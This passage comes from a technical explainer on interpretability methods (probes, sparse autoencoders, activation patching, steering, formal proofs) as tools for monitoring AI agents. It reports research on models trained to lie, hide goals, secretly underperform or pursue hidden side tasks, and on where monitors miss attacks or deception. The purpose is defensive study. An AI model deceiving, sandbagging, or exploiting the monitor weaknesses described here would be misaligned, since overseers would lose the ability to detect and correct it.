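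| Reader | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long inputs missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Linear probe, peak of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
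| Attention probe, highest-scoring short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

The first probe caught most short attacks and almost none of the long ones. Taking the highest score instead of the average finds a harmful request buried in a long input, but a long harmless input also has more places where the score can spike by accident. One such variant missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long inputs. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work, in the fourth row, computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. It did better on long inputs because of how it combines the scores, without being trained on long inputs. Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

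The selected probe still missed more than 40% of the rewritten attacks and 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns. A single overall error rate would have hidden these differences. It would also have depended on how the researchers weighted each kind of mistake. When choosing thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Sending the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

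Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained a probe to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while Claude is writing its answer. The probe must produce a score at every token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same innocent sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on both openings. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens to smooth out isolated spikes, and in training they gave the most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe could then give an innocent opening a low score, even in a harmful answer.

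The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to talk a model out of its safeguards. The threshold was set to flag 0.1% of a public set of ordinary conversations. At that threshold, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe that read all of the model's layers, and more succeeded when the probe read fewer layers. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did, which suggests that it responded partly to the subject of a request and not only to its danger.

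Anthropic then ran the whole system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic during December 2025, in a trial called a shadow deployment. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. The trial did not measure the false-positive rate, but even if every flag had been wrong, only about 0.05% of harmless requests would have been affected. It also did not measure how many harmful requests got through. To test whether such requests could get through, Anthropic relied on people who made about 198,000 attempts to attack the system over an estimated 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness, but none of them found a method that worked on all eight target questions.

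These results are strong for monitoring what people ask and what the model tells them. They don't carry over directly to the billing company's rule, because a judgement that the next action is out of scope may appear nowhere in the text, whereas a careful reader could usually recognise a request for malware from the request itself.

### Detecting deception

Deception is a better test of whether probes can read something the text doesn't reveal. AISI researchers Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may be lying, may believe the claim, or may only be repeating a trained response. They surveyed seven families of models that earlier work had trained for deception tests and found little evidence that most of them believed their false statements to be false.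 A probe's low score on these models could therefore mean that the probe failed or that the models weren't lying.

Earlier results also depended on how researchers set the threshold. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and corrected a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold, the share caught fell to 73.2%.

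The researchers then built their own tests. In the first, prompts gave 31 open models a reason to lie about facts they knew. For the second, the researchers trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine word endings when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks. The researchers kept only cases in which the model's chain of thought showed the hidden belief.

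The researchers scored the probes by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. An Apollo-type probe's median score fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. A new probe, which reads the activation when the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The Apollo-type probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it ranked lies above honest answers much more often than chance. But its threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary instructions and responses, apparently no longer separated the two. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected the cases in a way that favoured it.

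One reason for such failures may be that deception comes in several types. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general probe raised detection AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type in hindsight could have raised it by 0.108. They advise organisations to decide which deceptive behaviour worries them and build a probe for it.

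A more favourable result came from the research organisation FAR.AI in October 2026. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. Half the conversations contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. The researchers trained larger probes that read six layers and many tokens at once, and tested them on agents using software tools. Some agents were instructed to pursue a hidden side task as well as the user's task. After each tool call, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "Yes", then "No", and used the difference between the probe's two scores.

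On the SHADE-Arena tests, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions without its reasoning. The difference was larger at a strict false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor built on another large model, Kimi K3. Performance was still rising when the researchers ran out of training data.

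Of these experiments, this one is closest to the billing company's rule, since it tests whether an agent has gone beyond its instructions. But these agents had been told to do something else, whereas the billing agent would stray from its scope while doing its own task. Hollinsworth and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same harmless steps on which they counted false alarms, which guaranteed the 1% rate. A threshold fixed beforehand might have produced more false alarms or missed more sabotage. They asked the question after each tool call, so a company that wanted to pause the agent before the call would have to test a reading taken earlier.

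The researchers also tested eight models trained to lie, the kind on which the AISI probes had struggled. They asked the models whether they had particular hidden goals and measured how well the probe distinguished false denials from true ones. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about gender, and 0.63 for one that secretly underperformed in mathematics. They argue that this last model may not have believed, in that setting, that it had the goal. That is possible, and detection improved to 0.93 once the model had seen an example of its own behaviour. However, a much simpler measure, the relative probability that the model gave to admitting or denying the lie, did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

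When its instructions identified the user as an enterprise customer, one of the eight models steered questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When the instructions identified the user as being on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials that it had the goal of steering questions towards the company. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may not "believe" that it has this goal. On that interpretation, the probe made no mistake, but an auditor who tested the model only through free accounts would still have missed the behaviour.

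The two groups' results differ partly because larger probes and more varied data improved detection. They also differ partly because of how performance was measured, since an AUROC doesn't measure how well a probe works at a threshold fixed in advance. For now, a deception probe's high score is evidence about the kind of lie, the model and the setting tested.

### Reading without labels

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder tries to find concepts that nobody has chosen or labelled beforehand. It addresses the fact that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting the patterns for different concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. A single neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated things. As *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes, the autoencoder converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each remaining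 one stands for a single concept. In its usual form it computes

$$\mathbf{a} = \text{ReLU}(W_1\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_1), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_2\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_2,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to make

$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|$$

as small as possible. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction **ĥ** of the original activation. The second rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. No one has to say in advance what any feature means.

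Researchers then have to name the features, often by collecting the texts on which each feature is most active and asking a language model to describe what they share. Naseem warns that these descriptions may be after-the-fact rationalisations and are hard to validate. For example, a feature that responds most strongly to texts about unauthorised access might also respond weakly to thousands of harmless ones and miss some kinds of unauthorised access.

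In comparisons from 2025, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni and colleagues, features from sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple probes at detecting known concepts. The main advantage of an autoencoder is that it can reveal patterns nobody thought to label, which investigators can then build probes for. If a rule already names its concept and researchers have labels for it, a simple probe is the sensible first choice.

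Other tools turn activations directly into words. The oldest and simplest, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the step that normally converts the last layer's activation into probabilities for the next token. The result shows which words would be most probable if the model stopped at that layer. The method assumes that a middle layer represents information in the same way as the last one, which may not be true.

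Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced another lens, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts, to identify concepts the model is ready to put into words. The "global workspace" in the paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing remains inaccessible.

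The lens is better grounded than a correlation because it starts from an activation's effect on the output. But an average can be wrong in a particular case, and the lens covers only what the model could say. If most processing stays outside this space, as the paper's central comparison implies, a concept may play a part even when the lens shows no sign of it.

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and collected their replies in its *External commentary*. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, helped develop the neuroscientific theory. Their reply, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the paper, which changed partly in response to their questions. This is more scrutiny than most such papers receive before publication, but it bears mainly on how to interpret the results. To use the lens in a rule,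 a company would have to know how often the lens shows "unauthorised" when the model represents an action as unauthorised, and how often it shows the word when the model doesn't.

Activation oracles are language models trained to explain another model's activations in ordinary language. An investigator could ask one whether the coding agent represents its next action as permitted, without training a new probe. But an oracle can produce a plausible answer from general knowledge, much as the steered models described earlier produced made-up reasons for their choices. To check that an answer comes from the activations, researchers need test cases where they know the answer and the oracle could not infer it from the context, such as models with a secret trained into them.

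Hollinsworth and colleagues used oracles to investigate the model that underperformed in mathematics, and interpreted the results as evidence that the probe was working properly. Agreement between two tools is useful, but both could be wrong in the same way. In March 2026, three researchers, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, published a post titled *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*. Oracles are currently more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for triggering a response.

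### What a rule needs from a reading

The billing company must first define "out of scope" precisely enough that two people would label the same case the same way. The definition also determines what the probe will leave out. *Telling FIBS*, for instance, covers statements the model believes are false and excludes those that are true but misleading, so a company that used the paper's probes to enforce a rule against deception would enforce a narrower rule than the one it had written.

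The company must then label each example by what the model represents, not only by what the list of systems allows. If it labels every call to the database as out of scope, the probe will learn to predict breaches, including those in which the agent has misread the list. Such a probe might be more useful than the one the company planned, but it would enforce a different rule. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept several kinds of evidence that a model believes something, and two of them would suit the company. It could use cases in which the context clearly states that a system is off limits, or ask the same model in a separate run, with no task to complete and no reason to mislead, whether the system is on the list. Cooney and colleagues point out that any such check limits the test to beliefs that some method can already detect.

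The company should fix the threshold first, then measure recall and the false-positive rate on the agent's own tool calls. The sample should include long sessions, permitted logins and cases in which the agent considers using the database but decides against it. The company should report separate rates for these groups, since the Gemini probes did very well on some kinds of input and very badly on others. It also needs enough cases to estimate the rates precisely. If it tests 300 harmless calls and sees no false alarms, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. If the probe catches 45 of 50 out-of-scope cases, the true recall could be from about 79% to 96%.

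All of this applies to one version of the model. The weights **w** correspond to particular positions in an activation, and further training may change how the model represents the same concept. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for every model they tested, and the probes for hidden goals in *Telling FIBS* were also specific to each model, so good results across many models don't show whether an existing probe will still work after an update. Training a new probe doesn't always restore the old performance either. The AISI "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt told the model to keep the user's gender secret, but did worse on models that had learned to keep the secret through training.

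The type of probe that works best can also vary between models. On most of the larger models in *Telling FIBS*, all four designs had similar AUROCs, but on Kimi K3 the two most elaborate reached 0.98 and the simplest only 0.89. The company's error rate therefore applies only to the version of its coding agent that it tested. For each new version, it has to rerun the labelled cases, train a new probe if necessary and reset the threshold before the rule takes effect.

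## Testing whether the model uses what a tool reads

A probe can have a low, well-measured error rate and still read something that plays no part in the model's decision. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out that critics faulted early probes for lacking causal grounding, and that the same criticism applies to today's probes and sparse autoencoders. On the narrow definition they discuss, an account of a model is mechanistic only if it identifies the causes inside the model that turn an input into an output.

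How much it matters whether the model uses a representation depends on the purpose of reading it. The billing company wants its agent to pause when it represents an action as out of scope but is about to carry it out anyway. By then the representation has already failed to stop the agent, so an experiment showing that it had no influence on the action would not count against the rule. The company still has reason to check that the agent uses the representation for something, such as deciding when to ask for permission. If it doesn't, the probe may be detecting little more than the wording of the prompt, and the signal could fade in the next version of the model without any change in behaviour to warn the company. Steering the agent through a representation only works if the representation affects what the agent does, and the same is true of using it to explain why the agent acted as it did.

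### A readable property that gave no control

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, used the realization effect from behavioural economics as a test case. People who are losing at a casino tend to take bigger risks while they can still win the money back, and smaller ones once they have settled up and the loss is final. The researchers put similar situations to 25 language models and asked for a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The answers changed with the situation, but not in the human pattern. For example, the models bet more after larger settled losses, whereas people bet less.

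They then examined the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. They took 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open or already settled. At layer 18, they subtracted the average activation for open outcomes from the average for settled ones to get a direction. They then tested whether the settled version of each new pair lay further along this direction than the open version, which would happen half the time by chance. It did in 91% of 756 new pairs of the same kind and in 81% of 324 pairs that asked for a bet or an investment choice. On two small sets written by a different language model, it did in 93% of 28 pairs and 75% of 12.

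The strength of this reading barely predicted the bet. Across all prompts, a reading one standard deviation higher went with a bet 84 francs larger, but the difference shrank to a statistically insignificant 5 francs once the researchers accounted for the subject of the prompt, the amount at stake and similar factors. Within pairs, the correlation between the change in the reading and the change in the bet was 0.07, and for the risk level it was 0.00.

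Finally, they steered the model on 648 prompts by adding the direction to the last token's activation at layer 18, and compared the answers with the unsteered ones. Positive strengths push towards "settled" and negative ones towards "open". At each strength, between 473 and 483 pairs of answers were usable.

| Steering strength | Mean change in bet (francs) | Mean change in risk level | Median change in either |
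|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.09 | 0 |
| +50 | +7.2 | +0.01 | 0 |
| +75 | +8.2 | −0.03 | 0 |
| +100 | +15.2 | −0.05 | 0 |
| +150 | +12.8 | −0.08 | 0 |

The mean bet rose slightly with a push in either direction, and the typical answer did not change. If the direction controlled risk-taking, opposite pushes should have moved the bets in opposite directions.

This null result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Walsh and Barkett acknowledge that they steered one model at one layer and one token position. Because they changed only the last token, later layers could still get information about whether the loss was final from earlier tokens. They argue that weak steering can't explain the result, because negative steering would then at least have reversed the effect. But steering too weak to have an effect wouldn't reverse it either, and they tried only one negative strength.

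A positive control, a test in which steering ought to work, could have resolved this. When Gemma was asked to label each situation as settled or open, steering moved the answers in the right direction, but only slightly. Gemma labeled 12% of situations "settled" at a strength of −100, 14% without steering and 20% at +100. Even without steering, the labels were right only about half the time, and some prompts contained the instructions twice by mistake. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reliable reading doesn't guarantee control, but weak evidence that Gemma ignores whether a loss is settled.

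The same sequence of tests can also succeed, as it did with the tool-call direction in *Therefore I am. I Think*. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) sets out a stricter, two-way standard, under which adding a direction should produce the behaviour and removing it should suppress the behaviour. To remove a direction, a researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

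$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}},$$

where **v̂** is the direction scaled to length one. Adding a vector can force a behaviour by a route that the model never takes on its own. Suppression is better evidence that the model was relying on the direction in the first place.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching avoids artificial vectors by using activations that the model produced on another prompt. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give a suitable example: "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The natural next word is "Juana". In a second prompt, identical except that Juana does the giving, the next word should be "Kristi". To find out where the model keeps the difference, a researcher would:

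1. run the second prompt and save the activation at one place, say the last token at layer 10;
2. run the first prompt and overwrite the activation at the same place with the saved one;
3. let the remaining layers finish as usual and compare the model's scores for the two names.

Let *D* be the score for "Juana" minus the score for "Kristi". A common way to express the result is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{first}}}{D_{\text{second}} - D_{\text{first}}}.$$

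If *D* is 3 on the first prompt, −3 on the second and −1.5 after the patch, the effect is −4.5/−6, or 0.75. Swapping this one activation moved the output three-quarters of the way from one answer to the other. An effect near zero means the swap made almost no difference. Repeating the procedure at every layer and token maps where the difference between the prompts affects the answer.

A large effect doesn't show what the activation contained. It might have held the name "Kristi", or only the fact that the first person named was the giver. Geiger and colleagues developed a framework called causal abstraction to distinguish such possibilities. The researcher writes a simple algorithm that might describe the model. In a step called an interchange intervention, the researcher then replaces a value in the algorithm and the corresponding activation in the model with those from another input, and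 checks whether the algorithm and the model give the same answer.

Here the algorithm could record whether the giver is the first or second person named and answer with the other person. Suppose the activation comes from a prompt in which Omar and Lena find the mango and Omar gives it away, so the recorded value is "first". The researcher inserts this activation into the original prompt, where the giver, Kristi, is second. The algorithm answers "Kristi" when its value is changed to "first". If the model's activation held the name of the answer, the patched model would presumably say "Lena". If it held only the giver's position, the model would say "Kristi", which is wrong for both prompts.

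Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the model and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,M(b_n, s_n) = A(b_n, s_n)\,\big].$$

*M*(*b*, *s*) is the model's answer to prompt *b* after it receives an activation from prompt *s*, and *A*(*b*, *s*) is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they don't, so agreement in 90 of 100 pairs gives an IIA of 0.9.

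Models rarely store a value in a few neurons that hold nothing else. Geiger and colleagues' search method therefore learns a map φ that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. The method swaps only the coordinates that are supposed to hold the value, then converts the result back. In the original version, φ is essentially a rotation, so each new coordinate corresponds to a direction in the old activation.

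The billing company could pair sessions that differ only in whether the scope list includes the customer database. In the session where the database is allowed, it would replace the part of the activation that its probe reads with the same part from the session where the database is off limits. If the agent then asked for permission it did not need, the company would have evidence that the agent uses what the probe reads. Repeating the swap with sessions about a different forbidden system would help show that the activation represents the judgement that a system is off limits, and not just the word "database".

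### Why a swap can mislead

A swap can change the answer even when the model normally ignores the information. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first records the property of interest, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the answer if it were nonzero, but in practice it is always zero. The activation is (0, 0) on one prompt and (1, 0) on the other, so swapping either number alone between the prompts doesn't change the answer.

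Now suppose the researcher swaps only the part of the activation along the diagonal direction (1, 1), which a search for effective directions might well find. That part is (0.5, 0.5) for the second prompt, so the patched activation is also (0.5, 0.5). Its second number is no longer zero, so the answer changes. The researcher has found a direction that both tracks the property and alters the answer, although the property never affects the answer when the model runs unpatched. Sutter and colleagues cite 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues on "interpretability illusions" and note that other researchers have disputed some of the criticisms of causal abstraction.

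Researchers can also make the opposite error and conclude that a part is unused when the model normally relies on it. Models contain redundant parts, so when a researcher disables one, another may take over and the answer barely changes. Disabling several parts together could reveal the backup, but with 1,000 components there are already 499,500 pairs to test. A null result is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher has looked for other ways the model could produce the same answer.

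Sutter and colleagues found a more general problem with the map φ. They proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. One assumption is that every input produces a distinct activation at each layer, so a complicated enough φ can, in effect, recognise each input and rearrange the activations to suit the algorithm. The fit then comes from the map and is not evidence about the model.

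Their experiments also covered models that can't do the task. When φ was a neural network with eight layers, untrained language models with random weights scored close to 100% on the problem with the two names. On a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, a small network with random weights scored over 80%. Rotations gave more sensible results. On the language model that the researchers tested throughout training, the scores with rotations roughly followed the model's own ability and came close to 100% only at the end.

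Researchers who allow only rotations assume that the model stores information along straight directions, and there is strong evidence that some concepts aren't stored this way. But if they allow more flexible transformations, a high score means little. The choice resembles the one between a linear probe and a small neural network, and a similar control would help. Researchers could run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights and count only the improvement over that copy as evidence.

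### Following several steps at once

Patching tests one place at a time, but reasoning passes through many layers and tokens. To follow that reasoning, researchers need units they can name and links between those units. Attention is easier to follow than feedforward networks because its weights show which tokens each token drew on, whereas each feedforward neuron responds to several unrelated things.

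A transcoder is a substitute for one feedforward network. It takes the same input **h** and learns to produce the same output, but it does so through a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$\text{TC}(\mathbf{h}) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_1) + \mathbf{b}_2 \approx \text{feedforward}(\mathbf{h}),$$

where training makes σ leave most features at zero. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but reproduces its own input. It therefore describes a state of the model, while a transcoder imitates a step of its computation.

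Software can draw an attribution graph once transcoders replace the feedforward networks. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described the technique in 2025. The graph's nodes are the tokens of the text so far, the active features and the candidate next tokens. Each arrow's weight measures how much one node contributed to another. The software traces the strongest contributions back from the next token and drops the weak ones.

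Such a graph can cast doubt on the obvious reading of a chain of thought. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) examined why a reasoning model wrote "Wait" while solving a maths problem and then backtracked. The features that contributed most simply promote words of that kind, and features for checking the work or being unsure were apparently missing. However, the researchers built the graph to capture only differences between the reasoning model and its base model, so a check that the base model already performed might not appear as a feature.

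Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, asked whether the structure of these graphs can reveal faulty reasoning. For their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, they took Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model prompted to reason step by step, and replaced its feedforward networks with transcoders. They drew a graph for each written step and kept only the nodes and arrows that most influenced the output. They then summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely the arrows connected them. Finally, they trained a standard classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

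| Task | AUROC, graph classifier | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, linear probe | Correct steps flagged when the graph classifier catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 79% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 37% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 80% |

The graph classifier beat every other method, including probes, which did little better than chance. But it would still be a poor way to detect errors. Only 0.2% of the steps in the logical task were wrong, so in 1,000 steps it would catch about two errors and flag nearly 800 correct steps.

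The signs of a faulty step also differ from task to task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on the school problems, and one trained on logical expressions scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks brought the score back to 0.91 for arithmetic and 0.71 for the school problems, but only to 0.65 for the logical expressions. A company would have to train such a classifier on every kind of reasoning its rule covers.

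Despite the method's name, most of this evidence is correlational, because a classifier is again predicting labels from patterns. Zhao and colleagues intervened on the model in two cases. Given the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 before adding. The graph contained a strongly active feature in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model added first and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature. These two selected examples show that such repairs are possible, but not how often they work, and the researchers consider the method to require too much computation for routine use. It also leaves a gap for the billing company, because a flawless step can still lead to an unauthorised login.

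Another way to follow several steps is to change the written reasoning and see what happens next, as Somov and colleagues did with rubrics and program records. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent test for models that drive cars, which is to change the written decision, for instance from keeping the lane to turning right, and see whether the car turns.

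Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, combined an edit of this kind with a reading at every step. Their model, Qwen 3-4B, had to decide whether to fulfil requests for playlists, some of them hateful or harmful. They first found a safety direction **v**, choosing one whose removal suppressed refusals and whose addition could induce them. For each written step *s*, they averaged the activations of its tokens into **h**<sub>s</sub> and measured how closely it lined up with that direction:

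$$\alpha_s = \frac{\mathbf{h}_s\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_s\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

They then inserted a flawed step in the middle of the reasoning and let the model continue. They called a case hard if the flaw changed the result and easy if it didn't. The safety signal stayed shifted for several steps in hard cases, but in easy cases it moved only briefly before returning to its earlier course.

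Li and colleagues conclude that the model used its written reasoning in the hard cases but not in the easy ones. Their test of the outcome supports this better than the safety signal does. The signal is weaker evidence because they had already sorted the cases by whether the flaw changed the result, and after a flaw that did, the model writes different text, which could by itself keep the signal shifted. To show that the flaw changed the decision through the signal, they would have to reset the signal after the flawed step and check whether the original decision came back.

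### From tested examples to proofs

A probe's accuracy on new cases shows a correlation, so the information is there to read. A successful patch or removal is stronger evidence because it shows that changing the activation changed the behaviour, but only on the prompts tested. A proof can cover every input in a stated set, including untested ones.

This ranking orders claims by how firmly they hold, but a firm claim may not be the one a user needs. Someone could prove that a probe's score stays above its threshold for a whole set of prompts, and the model might still ignore what the probe reads. If the billing company wanted to steer its agent, a convincing patching experiment would be more useful than that proof.

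Proving something about a small set of inputs takes no special mathematics, because the company can test every one. If the agent could only send one of 50 commands to one of 200 servers in an otherwise fixed session, the company could test all 10,000 combinations. Ordinary language has far too many variations to test this way. A 20-word sentence with five choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions.

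Rewording a sentence can greatly change which features a tool finds, and a test that uses only the original sentences would miss this. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording, using sparse autoencoders and transcoders from five families of small open models. The rewording was either a synonym for a single word or a language model's rephrasing of the whole sentence. Averaged over layers, roughly 11 to 18 of the features remained in the top 20 after a single synonym, and roughly 5 to 14 after a full rephrasing, depending on the model and the tool. In one example, a slight change of wording switched the features for a request about growing a pathogen to workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. The tools don't account for all of this instability, because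 GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-synonym changes.

Formal verification works with ranges of inputs instead of lists. Suppose that *x* and *y* can each be anything from 0 to 1. Then 2*x* − *y* must lie between −1 and 2, and after a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, the result must lie between 0 and 2. Software can compute such ranges layer by layer through a network, and the resulting bounds hold for every input in the starting range. But the ranges become wider than necessary. If a later layer subtracts this result from itself, the true answer is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges gives a range of −2 to 2. Over many layers, the excess can make the bounds too wide to be useful.

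Knowing how a network works can make the proof easier. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. They proved minimum accuracies for models from 151 training runs and compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. This is a good argument for formal methods even where complete proofs are out of reach, because they let researchers judge an explanation without relying on how plausible it sounds.

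The main obstacle they identified was "structureless errors", small deviations from the explanation that follow no pattern. Because there is no pattern, a short proof has to allow for the worst case, and the allowances compound. Larger models presumably have many more of these errors.

Two papers offer guarantees for circuits, the small subnetworks responsible for a particular behaviour, and demonstrate them on image recognition. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that provably agree with the full model across a continuous range of inputs. It can also certify that the agreement holds across a whole range of patches, rather than only the ones sampled in an experiment. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the problem that the circuit researchers find often depends on the examples they chose. Its method keeps only the neurons that are provably stable. For the category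 "African crocodile", it kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out an unstable one that responds to birds.

For language models, Ladner and Althoff claim the first formal guarantees of this kind. They prove how far a transcoder or sparse autoencoder can stray from the part of the model that it stands for. Take a region *H* of possible activations at one layer. A transcoder is δ-equivalent to the feedforward network if

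$$\max_i\,\big|\,\text{feedforward}(\mathbf{h})_i - \text{TC}(\mathbf{h})_i\,\big| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } \mathbf{h}\in H,$$

so that no number in the output differs by more than δ. To build *H*, they collected the activations from reworded sentences and included every point between them. Verification software then looked for the smallest δ it could prove, while an attack searched for the largest difference it could find. The true value lies between the two.

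They did this at every layer of a version of GPT-2 whose activations have only 768 numbers. At an early layer, the sparse autoencoder's error stayed below 1, which is about as much as rewording changes the model's own activations. At later layers the errors grew, arguably too large for anyone to interpret the features. The attack found large errors there too, so these were not just overestimates by the verification software. Training one autoencoder to account for these errors cut the proven bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably survived rewording, which the researchers attribute at least partly to GPT-2 itself.

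All these guarantees apply to one layer at a time. Covering the whole model would require the region for each block of layers to contain everything the previous block can produce, but at layer 6 of GPT-2 the region was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff report that they can also verify single layers of newer models, including Llama 3.2 1B (about a billion parameters). Tools for reading and steering already run on models 70 times that size.

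Even a complete proof that a replacement network is faithful to the model would leave a gap that matters for rules. Ladner and Althoff point out that a faithful replacement can still lack a feature for a particular unsafe concept. An auditor searching its features for "unauthorised" would then find nothing.

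## Changing reasoning by steering activations

The billing company might prefer its agent to notice the limit, ask for permission and carry on with the rest of the repair, rather than stop whenever it comes across the customer database. Steering could in principle produce this behaviour, but some directions have a strong effect and others have almost none. The tool-call direction in *Therefore I am. I Think* reversed many choices, while Walsh and Barkett's direction for settled losses barely changed the bets.

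### Building and applying a steering vector

The company could build its vector as the tool-call researchers did. It would take the average activation at one layer over examples that show the wanted behaviour, *D*<sub>+</sub>, and subtract the average over examples that don't, *D*<sub>−</sub>:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p\in D_+}\mathbf{h}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p\in D_-}\mathbf{h}(p).$$

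While the model runs, software replaces **h** with **h′** = **h** + α**v** at the same layer, often at every token. The model's weights don't change, and setting α to zero restores its original behavior.

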